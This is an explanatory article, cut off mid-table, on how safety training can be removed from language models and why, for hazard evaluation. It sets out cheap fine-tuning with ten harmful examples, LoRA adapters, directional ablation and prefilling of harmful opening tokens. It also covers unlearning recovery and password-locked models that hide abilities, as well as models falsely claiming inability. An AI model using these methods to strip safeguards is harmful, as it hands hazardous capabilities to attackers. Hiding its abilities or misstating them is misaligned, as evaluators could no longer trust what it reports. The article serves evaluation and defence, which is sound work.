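# Recovering refused knowledge by removing a model's safety training

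## What refusal training changes, and the difference between willing and able

Companies that offer large language models to the public usually train them to decline certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or with breaking into computer systems. This refusal training changes how a model responds, but it doesn't necessarily remove the knowledge it would need to answer. Measuring how dangerous a model could be requires separating willingness from ability, because a model scores nothing on a test question it declines, even if it could have answered. Researchers and developers therefore also examine versions of a model that no longer refuse.

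### How a model gains knowledge and then learns to refuse

Developers build a model in stages, of which pretraining is usually the most expensive. During pretraining, the model predicts text from an enormous collection, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that set how strongly the model's internal units affect one another. They remain after training ends, and the model relies on them to recall anything it learned about chemistry or French history. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that pretraining involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but only continues whatever text it receives.

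Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Part of it is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a comparatively small set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are dialogues that the model learns to imitate. Another part is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward the outputs people prefer and penalise the rest. Refusal training uses the same methods to teach the model to decline requests that its developer judges harmful. The resulting safety-trained model is usually the version the public gets.

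The order of these stages can vary. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, note that developers may train for helpfulness and refusal together, in which case an earlier version without refusals may never have existed. Safety training can also begin during pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that the earlier models received it, the more readily they complied with harmless requests.

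Still, an influential view, which Zhou and colleagues called the superficial alignment hypothesis in 2023, holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it a format and a style. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, lists several findings in its favour, among them that a few well-chosen examples or a suitable prompt can draw much of an assistant's behaviour out of a base model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reframes the question as how much information it takes to bring a model to a given level of performance. In one open model, SmolLM3, post-training raised the score in mathematical reasoning from 58.4% to 82.8%. More importantly, it greatly reduced the information needed to reach strong performance, which pretraining had already put within reach. However, the post-training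 data included training material for the same benchmark, which may explain part of the gain.

Studies of models' internals are also roughly consistent with the view that knowledge comes mostly from pretraining and refusal mostly from post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that post-training leaves facts stored in the same places, though it also develops some new representations of knowledge. The internal pattern associated with refusal, however, differs between a base model and its post-trained version.

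Laubrock's own experiments complicate the word "superficial". Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions on a harmless task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training made those answers worse on average. On another task, judging whether negated statements were true, post-training corrected answers that several base models had got wrong even though their internal states encoded whether the statements were true. In both tasks, post-training mainly changed how the models turned their internal states into answers, but the change was not confined to the final steps of processing. Neither task involved refusals, so the results support the general picture but prove nothing about hazardous knowledge in particular.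 Developers can also filter hazardous material out of the pretraining data, which may leave little to recover.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through several dozen layers of computation. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. It computes new activations for every prompt, using the same weights.

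The residual stream is the running list of numbers, one list per token, that every layer reads and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step from one layer to the next as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation:

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l. Attn is the attention module, which carries information between tokens, and MLP transforms the list of numbers at each token separately. Attention lets the numbers at one position depend on earlier positions but not later ones. The model produces the next token of its answer from the numbers at the last position after the final layer.

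The plus signs mean that each layer adds to the stream instead of overwriting it, so at any depth the stream equals the initial representation of the tokens plus everything the layers have written so far. Later layers can read what a layer writes, and a researcher can subtract it. A list of, say, four thousand numbers is also a point in a space of four thousand dimensions, and some concepts correspond approximately to a direction in that space. Refusal appears to be one such concept, although Barez and colleagues caution that finding such a direction does not rule out other internal representations of refusal.

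### Four cases behind one score

Suppose an evaluator asks a model an open question, one it must answer in its own words without a list of options. "Knows" here means that the model can give the correct answer when it complies. There are then four possibilities.

| Case | Response | Score if refusals count as errors | Result once refusals are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows and answers | Correct answer | High | No change |
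| Knows and refuses | Refusal | Low | Correct answer |
| Does not know and refuses | Refusal | Low | Wrong or empty answer |
| Does not know and tries | Wrong answer | Low | No change |

The same model can fall into different rows for different questions, and knowledge comes in degrees. Even without these complications, a refusal is hard to interpret, because a model that knows the answer and refuses gives the same response, and gets the same mark, as one that does not know and refuses.

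A little arithmetic makes it exact. Let C be the compliance rate, the share of the questions that the model answers, and A its accuracy on those it answers. If refusals count as errors, the score is

S = C × A

A model can score 9% by answering 10% of the questions and getting 90% of those right, or by answering 90% and getting 10% of those right. Reporting C, the share of questions answered, distinguishes these cases, but it does not show how the model would have done on the questions it declined. When C is zero, A, the accuracy on answered questions, is undefined. This happened in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of three biosecurity tasks, where Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every sample of one task. On another, GPT-5.4 was the only model that refused anything.

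Counting refusals as errors makes sense in some settings. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese licensing examinations for the health professions, does so to keep the denominator equal for all models and to stop a model from raising its score by skipping hard items. In a hazard assessment, the same rule leads an evaluator to mistake unwillingness for ignorance and conclude that the model is safer than it is.

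Results on ordinary medical questions show how misleading such a score can be. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) compared that Anthropic model with three others on eight benchmarks. On every benchmark where Fable 5 refused more than a negligible share of the questions, it ranked last when refusals were counted as errors and first when they were excluded. Excluding refusals can inflate the score of a model that refuses the hard questions, but that seems unlikely to be the main explanation here. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 missed.

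A refusal may not show whether a model is unwilling or unable to answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set held one prompt that nobody could answer (about something fictional, for example), one that a model should decline for safety, and an answerable twin of each. In three model families, the average internal shift from an answerable twin to its refused counterpart pointed in similar directions for the two kinds of refusal. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, reached 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer of closest agreement. Differences remained, especially in the upper layers, so a model's internal state holds some clue to why it refused. But even knowing the reason for certain would not show whether the model could have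 answered, because a model can decline for safety a question that it could not have answered anyway. A model's claims of inability are also unreliable. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) examined demonstrably false claims of inability that were triggered merely by the presence of a tool the model did not need.

Survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa provide more direct evidence that a model can know something it refuses to say. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on such questions and, when a model refused, examined the probabilities it assigned to the permitted answers. On the 29 most sensitive questions, these probabilities matched the real survey results slightly better than the answers the models gave freely (0.718 against 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match). In one model, OLMo-32B, the refusal rate on these questions rose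 from 9% to 36% over successive stages of post-training, while accuracy on the questions it still answered did not fall. The difference between the two scores is small and did not hold on average across a wider set of 222 questions, but it does count against the idea that a refusal means the model lacks the knowledge.

### Drawing out what a model can do

Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance, and it includes better prompts, access to tools, repeated attempts and extra training. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting hazard tests, requires developers to list their elicitation methods, because identical models can score very differently on the same task and only the best available methods reveal the upper end of what they can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation method is "really just a claim about a testing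 configuration". Refusals are an unusual elicitation problem because the developer put the obstacle there on purpose. How hard an evaluator should work to get past it depends on who might try the same thing later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which counts fine-tuning as elicitation and ties the effort to the resources of the actors the developer is worried about.

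Multiple-choice tests avoid some refusals. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that models correctly answered many hazard-related items when they only had to pick a letter, but refused the same items when the options were removed. Picking the right letter is a narrower skill than giving a useful answer, though, so researchers have to remove the refusals to test a model's free-form answers. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) use two interventions for this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a small set of examples until it complies. Directional ablation requires no training. It removes the component of the model's activations along the refusal direction, which on average separates prompts the model refuses from prompts it answers. Provided that the intervention neither taught the model the subject nor damaged it, correct answers show that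 the model had the knowledge but refused to give it. If the model complies but answers badly, it probably lacked the knowledge.

The idea that refusal training is easy to undo is only a few years old. In 2023 several groups reported that modest fine-tuning undid it in open models, and one group did the same to a closed model through the company's own fine-tuning service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises this literature as showing that such safety behaviour is "shallow and cheaply reversible". Directional ablation followed in 2024, as did WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber hazards. Yet when Bowen and colleagues reviewed developers' safety reports in 2025, they found that companies still rarely tested their models both with and without safeguards.

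### Open weights and closed services

The implications of a model's place in the table depend on who can modify the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. The company behind a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. Some companies also offer a fine-tuning service.

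People who download an open-weight model can try to remove its refusals by retraining it or editing its activations, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore holds that any safeguard added after pretraining must survive adversarial fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise holds that a worst-case assessment must consider what a model could do after malicious fine-tuning. To a determined user, a model that refuses to share what it knows may differ little from one that answers. The developer has to find out which kind it has before release, because it cannot correct the model afterwards.

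According to Bowen and colleagues, a model that refuses reliably and lacks dangerous capabilities is probably safe to release, whether as a service or as downloadable weights. If a model refuses reliably but has those capabilities, it may be fit for a restricted service, but the company should not release its weights. The two models would look alike on open-ended questions because both would refuse. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, were close to such a pair. Each complied with only 10–15% of 39 hazardous chemistry questions, but o1 scored 70–75% on the chemistry part of WMDP, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 55%.

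Closed models have more protection. Outsiders cannot access the activations, and the company can add filters and watch for misuse. Sometimes a separate classifier, rather than the model, blocks the request, which makes it harder still for an outside tester to infer ability from refusals. But people keep finding prompts that get round safeguards, users have removed refusals through fine-tuning services, and someone could steal the weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case as of December 2025. A company that knows only how often its model refuses cannot judge how much would be lost if one of these protections failed, or how much to spend on them.

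## Fine-tuning on a few examples

The groups that undid refusal training by fine-tuning in 2023 needed very little data, sometimes only ten examples, to make a model answer many harmful requests it had previously declined. Ten examples can hardly teach a model a subject, so it must have already known most of what it answers correctly after fine-tuning. Hazard testing relies on this inference, and researchers have since found ways to check it.

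### What fine-tuning optimises

A fine-tuning example consists of an input and a target answer. Let θ stand for the weights of the finished model and Δθ for the change that further training makes to them. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe fine-tuning as a search for the Δθ that maximises

Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here uᵢ is the user's message in example i, sᵢ is the standing instruction that precedes it, and aᵢ is the target answer. The expression p(…) is the probability that the model with changed weights assigns to that answer.

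A model writes an answer one token at a time, so the log-probability of the whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Raising a target token's probability from 1% to 90% increases its log-probability from about −4.6 to about −0.1. Raising it from 90% to 100% would add only about 0.1 more. Training therefore has the most effect where the model gives the target answer a low probability.

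For a safety-trained model, a helpful answer to a harmful request is unlikely in this sense. Training on such answers raises their probability and, because probabilities add up to one, lowers the probability of a refusal. The loss doesn't reward the model for keeping its other habits, so they survive only to the extent that the weight changes happen not to affect them. Refusal training by imitation uses the same loss with refusals as the target answers, so later fine-tuning can shift the probabilities in the opposite direction.

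### Ten examples

Qi and colleagues studied what happens to a model's refusals when customers adapt it to their own purposes. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its service. Both models are now several generations old.

Their test had 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibited. None of them appeared in the training examples. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5 by how far it violated the policies, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers rated 5. The table gives this rate before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on 10, 50 or 100 examples of complying with harmful requests.

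| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Training the Llama model on ten examples took five gradient steps, or five adjustments to its weights. The same experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. Beyond 50 examples, more data made little difference to either model. This would fit a model that only had to change its response to harmful requests, since a model learning new material would normally keep improving with more data.

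The harmfulness rates in the table may understate how often the models complied, because a vague or half-helpful answer might receive a 3, which counts as neither a refusal nor a success. Mixing 100 safety examples with the 100 harmful ones in the training data lowered the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above its rate before fine-tuning.

They then fine-tuned the same models on harmless collections of instructions and answers, the kind a customer might use to make a model more useful. This weakened the models' safety training less. After one pass through the data, the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with one collection and from 4.5% to 23.9% with another. For the Llama model, it rose from below 1% to between 12% and 19%. The starting figures vary because each collection came with its own standing instruction. In both models, safety declined more in some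 categories than others, including fraud and political campaigning.

### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory, because the training algorithm stores running averages for each number it adjusts. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves each original weight matrix unchanged and trains a small correction beside it. If x is the list of numbers that enters a matrix W, and h is the list that comes out, the adapted model computes

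h = Wx + BAx

The matrices A and B are thin. In a rank-16 adapter, A reduces the incoming list to 16 numbers and B expands those 16 back to full length. Training adjusts only A and B. Because B starts as all zeros, the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original.

The saving is easy to work out. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the size of an adapter as its rank multiplied by the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs, while the full matrix has as many entries as the product of the two. For a matrix with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs:

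Full matrix: 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864

Rank-16 adapter: 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144

The adapter has about 0.4% as many numbers as the matrix it corrects. *LoRA* reports that the method can cut trainable parameters for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 and the memory requirement by a factor of three.

A low rank also limits what the correction can do. For any x, BAx is a combination of the 16 columns of B, so the adapter can change this matrix's output along only 16 directions in an 8,192-dimensional space. That may be enough to change a habit. An adapter might still be able to store facts, since a large model has hundreds of matrices and the 262,144 numbers in each correction can hold a fair amount of information. The argument that fine-tuning adds no new knowledge therefore has to rest on how little the training data contain.

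Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) applied the method to the largest model in Meta's Llama 2 family in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. They spent less than $200 and used a single GPU, the type of processor developers use to train models. The adapted model refused five of the 520 harmful instructions in an existing set. It also refused five of the 783 instructions in a set the researchers had written with the help of GPT-4, while the original model had refused 744 of them. Residual refusal, the share of harmful requests still refused after an attempt to remove refusals, was therefore about 1% or less.

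They also tested 103 questions about copyright, a subject their training data did not cover. Including these raised the residual refusal rate to 1.9%, which implies about a dozen refusals among the 103. Compliance therefore extended to a category outside the training data, though less completely than in the trained categories.

Lermen and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and on their own test set a person also read every response. This count measures only whether the model declined, so a useless answer still counts as compliance. They used two general tests to check whether the fine-tuning had harmed the model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the score went from 0.62 to 0.63. On HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation, it went from 0.82 to 0.83. The gains are too small to mean much, but the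 tests would have shown a serious loss of general knowledge. Neither test measures whether the model correctly answered the questions it used to refuse.

### Why ten examples cannot teach a subject

The inference from willingness to prior knowledge can be set out in steps.

1. A safety-trained model declines questions on some subject.
2. An evaluator fine-tunes it on a handful of examples that contain nothing about that subject.
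3. The model now answers the questions, and gets more of them right than guesswork would allow.
4. The facts in its answers came from the new examples, from the wording of the questions, or from the weights as they were before.
5. The examples do not contain the facts, and the evaluator has chosen questions whose wording does not give them away. The original weights must have held them.

The argument works only if the answers are correct, which the 2023 experiments did not establish. GPT-4 judged whether an answer broke the rules, and confident but false instructions break them too. Qi and colleagues therefore showed that the models would give prohibited answers, but not that they could give correct ones. Testing for correctness requires questions with known answers, such as those in WMDP, and some way to account for lucky guesses.

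*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) offers an information-theoretic explanation of how so little data can change a model so much. Suppose a learner already has m possible rules for responding and is unsure which applies. A single example that fits only one of the rules removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty, or ten bits if there are 1,024 rules. The choice between refusing and answering involves far fewer than 1,024 options.

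Learning a subject takes many more examples. If the subject consists of n unrelated facts and examples arrive at random, a learner needs on average n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) examples to see every fact at least once, or about 7,500 for 1,000 facts. Real subjects are not lists of unrelated facts, and Donoway and colleagues present both calculations as toy models, but the difference between the two results is large enough to hold despite considerable simplification.

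They also define a quantity that an evaluator can compute from a training run, called excess description length:

EDL = Σᵢ [ℓᵢ − L]

Here ℓᵢ is the model's error, −log p of the correct answer, on example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average error on new examples. The sum measures, in bits, how much the model has learned that helps with new examples. If the answers in the training data are random, the sum is about zero however long the training lasts, because memorising them doesn't help the model predict other answers.

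*Bits That Count* applied this measure to several families of models on tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Bringing out an ability that a model already had took orders of magnitude less information than teaching it a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out much of the existing ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training between 1,000 and some tens of thousands closed 95% of it. The adapter in the calculation above has 262,144 parameters. The tasks were ordinary ones, not ones that models refuse, so these results support the argument by analogy.

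### Testing the argument

A more direct test comes from research on unlearning, which is training meant to delete particular knowledge from a model. Like a model that refuses, an unlearned model no longer gives answers it once could, and researchers want to know whether the knowledge is gone or only inaccessible.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition. Let Y be the true answer to a question, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

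I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Take the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If a model has truly lost that date, its weights should look no different from those it would have had if the year had been 1949.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so they estimated it by experiment. They collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of various twentieth-century events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. For every unlearning method that left the model's remaining abilities largely intact, accuracy on the 157 returned to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. Retraining the original model too cancels out whatever a model gains from practice with the question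 format.

Two further experiments support this result. Deeb and Roger retrained a model on some of a set of invented birthdays it had never seen, and its accuracy on the rest was at most 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They also built a model that certainly still contained the facts after unlearning. They taught it the birthdays to 98% accuracy by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, but retraining on some of the birthdays raised it to 83% on the others.

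Retraining can recover deleted knowledge even when the training examples are unrelated to it. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) took models treated with one leading unlearning method and recovered most of the supposedly deleted knowledge by training on ten unrelated examples. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) restored accuracy almost completely by training on unrelated data.

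If fine-tuning only uncovers knowledge a model already has, it should do little for a model that never learned the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pretraining models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them without the biology texts most relevant to WMDP. Fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles left the scores of these filtered models unchanged. The same fine-tuning quickly undid the safeguard in models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it. The filtered models also substantially resisted training on the missing material itself, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The ten examples that unlocked GPT-3.5 Turbo are a tiny amount of data by comparison.

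Fine-tuning gives better evidence that a model has knowledge than that it lacks it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) studied models trained to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on one hidden ability often brought back others, even some locked with different passwords. But it could be unreliable when good demonstrations were unavailable, which may well happen when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing them. Bad answers after fine-tuning therefore don't prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

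### When fine-tuning does teach

The argument weakens as the training data grow and move closer to the subject of the test. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied an extreme case in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, they trained it on biology and cybersecurity tasks, with web access for biology, to make it as capable as possible in both fields. The resulting model still scored below OpenAI o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" threshold in both fields.

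That is a sensible way to estimate what a well-resourced group could get the model to do, and it informed OpenAI's decision to release the model. But it doesn't reliably show what the model knew beforehand, because a correct answer might come from the original weights, the new training or a web page. To measure knowledge hidden by refusals, an evaluator needs a small training set that doesn't cover the subject and, ideally, a comparison model that didn't refuse before it was given the same training.

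### Why harmless data also erode refusal

Harmless training data contain no hazardous facts, which makes them the clearest case for the information argument. It is not surprising that a model trained to comply with harmful requests does so, but it is less obvious why training on general instruction data should have a similar effect.

Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might be forgetting its refusal training, or that training for helpfulness might work against it. Later researchers have proposed many other causes. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several, including that refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, that it depends on a small share of the parameters, and that the much larger volume of pretraining pulls a model back towards its earlier behaviour.

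One proposal is that a few unusual examples cause the loss of safety. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, selected the 100 strongest statistical outliers from each of two harmless collections. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on these outliers raised its average harmfulness, on the same scale of 1 to 5, from 1.18 to 3.47 with one collection and 3.71 with the other. Openly harmful examples raised it to 3.55, while 100 random examples from each of the harmless collections left it almost unchanged, at 1.13 and 1.21.

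Outliers can make the damage to refusal worse, but filtering them out does not prevent it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that after Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on 100 harmless examples, the share of harmful requests it answered unsafely rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Training on the examples whose effect conflicted least with refusal still raised the share above 50%.

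The two results on random examples differ widely, which may be partly due to differences in the models and measures. Another likely reason is how much the training changed the weights. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, full fine-tuning on 100 examples also cut the Llama model's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%, so it did considerable damage beyond weakening refusals. When they trained a low-rank adapter on 100 examples instead, the MMLU score hardly changed and only 2.4% of answers were unsafe. With 5,000 examples the unsafe share reached 44.8%, so adapters seem to delay the loss of refusals without preventing it.

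Their explanation is that refusal training teaches a model to route requests it recognises as harmful towards a refusal, and that fine-tuning disturbs this routing but leaves the recognition in place. They measured how sharply the model's probability of giving the right output responds to small changes in its weights. In part of the last layer, this sensitivity increased 11.2-fold for refusals after harmless fine-tuning, but only about 1.2-fold for science questions. They also decoded the model's intermediate layers as though each were the last. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying overtook it.

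Copying the last layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. A model computes its next token almost directly from those activations, so a result near 100% was to be expected whatever the cause. The ease of repair is more persuasive evidence. Ten safety examples were enough to reduce the share of unsafe answers to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. By the same information argument as before, ten examples cannot teach a model to recognise harmful requests across 11 categories, so it must have kept that ability while it was complying with them. The study covered only two model families, both with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

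*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looks instead at how the training data changes the model's behavior. Safety-trained models refuse some harmless requests, for instance because they are phrased like harmful ones. Training a model to answer such requests moves it from refusing to complying, just as harmful training does, and the shift can carry over to harmful requests. The paper reports that ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage, which fits this account, since a model already answers most of the requests in such data.

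The shift carries over under two conditions. The model must at first refuse a large share of the training requests, and no superficial feature can let it fit the answers without becoming less inclined to refuse in general. In one comparison, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially refused more than 90% of the training requests in both versions. After training, it complied with 5% of harmful requests where such a shortcut existed and 69% where it did not. Each version was trained only once, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

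It is less clear how much of the model's internal refusal mechanism survives fine-tuning. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples and found that harmful prompts then produced weaker refusal-related activations. The region of activation space associated with refusal had also begun to shift. This seems to conflict with the idea that fine-tuning disturbs only the last stage of processing, although harmful examples may affect the model differently from harmless ones. When Asif and Amiri penalised changes in that region while training models on ordinary tasks, the models learned the tasks and still refused at close to their original rate.

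## Refusal in the first few words of an answer

The most developed explanation for why refusals are so fragile is that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Xiangyu Qi also led the 2023 experiments in which ten examples undid refusals, and the later paper helps explain why so few were enough.

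### One token at a time

To write an answer, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability of each token depends on the tokens already written. In pretraining, a model learns that a reply to a request usually continues as it began, whether it began by declining or by agreeing to help.

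Because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, refusal training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the first token's probability. Qi and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the first token of a harmful answer has probability zero but the rest would follow it with certainty. This model would appear perfectly safe in ordinary tests, but it would complete the harmful answer if it were given the first token.

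Real models resemble this case. On the 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 study, Llama-2-7b-Chat began with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time, and a safety-trained Gemma model from Google began with the same phrase 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues then took the base versions, which had no refusal training, and started their answers with stock refusals. The harmfulness rate of the Llama base model fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and that of the Gemma base model fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The base models could already continue a refusal, so refusal training could achieve most of its effect by teaching them to start one. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) gives examples from a newer base model, Olmo-3-7B, in which a short cue induced or suppressed a refusal.

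### Comparing two models token by token

To find where a safety-trained model differs from its base model, Qi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

Here P(v) is the probability the safety-trained model assigns to v as the next token, and Q(v) is the probability the base model assigns to it. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical.

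Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. At the first position, the safety-trained model gives them 99% and 1%, and the base model gives them 30% and 70%. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.30) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.70) ≈ 1.18 − 0.04 = 1.14

Now suppose that both models are partway through a harmful answer. The safety-trained model gives a 10% probability to turning back and the base model gives 5%:

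0.10 × ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.95) ≈ 0.07 − 0.05 = 0.02

The divergence is more than fifty times smaller. Divergence also depends on the order of the models. Swapping P and Q in the first calculation gives 2.62.

The researchers used a GPT-3.5 Turbo model whose refusals they had removed to generate a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions. They then measured how much the safety-trained and base models' predictions diverged at each token of these answers. In both the Llama and the Gemma pair, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted the rest of it much as the base model did. This suggests that refusal training had left the ability to write such answers largely intact.

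They also tested this directly by giving Llama-2-7b-Chat the opening tokens of a harmful answer and letting it continue. With no tokens supplied, the harmfulness rate was zero. It rose to 42.1% with five tokens and 57.0% with forty. In the remaining cases, the model evidently either went back to refusing or gave answers that fell short of the top harmfulness rating.

This test shows how far into an answer refusal training still has an effect, but it is a poor measure of knowledge. The fixed tokens came from another model and may have supplied part of the content, and GPT-4 rated the answers for harmfulness, not accuracy.

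### Why fine-tuning works so fast

If a model gives a target token probability p, fine-tuning pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. The push is 0.99 for a token at 1% and 0.10 for a token at 90%. In a harmful answer, a model with shallow safety training gives very low probabilities to the opening tokens but not to most of the later ones, so fine-tuning pushes hardest on the opening.

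When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss, the gradients and the divergence from the original model were all largest at the first few tokens. The harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Fine-tuning needed to change only a small part of the model's behaviour, at the first few tokens, where the training signal was strongest.

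They found a similar pattern with harmless data. Safety-trained models tend to open ordinary answers with a stock friendly phrase, whereas many training sets go straight to the answer. This mismatch produces large gradients at the first few tokens, which may disturb refusals as a side effect. On a summarisation dataset, nearly all of the damage came in the first ten updates, after which the harmfulness rate was 22.1%, compared with 25.5% after more than 600. The timing fits their explanation but does not rule out other proposed causes.

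### Training a model to recover

If refusals are weak because they are shallow, deeper ones should hold up better. To test this, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on unnatural answers that begin harmfully and then break off into a refusal. For a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r, the training minimises

−log p(r | x, h≤ₖ)

where h≤ₖ is the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number up to a chosen maximum. The researchers mixed in harmless requests with the model's own original answers to preserve its other behaviour.

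The table shows the harmfulness rate when they fixed the first 5, 20, 40 or 160 tokens of an answer.

| Longest harmful opening in training | 5 fixed | 20 fixed | 40 fixed | 160 fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
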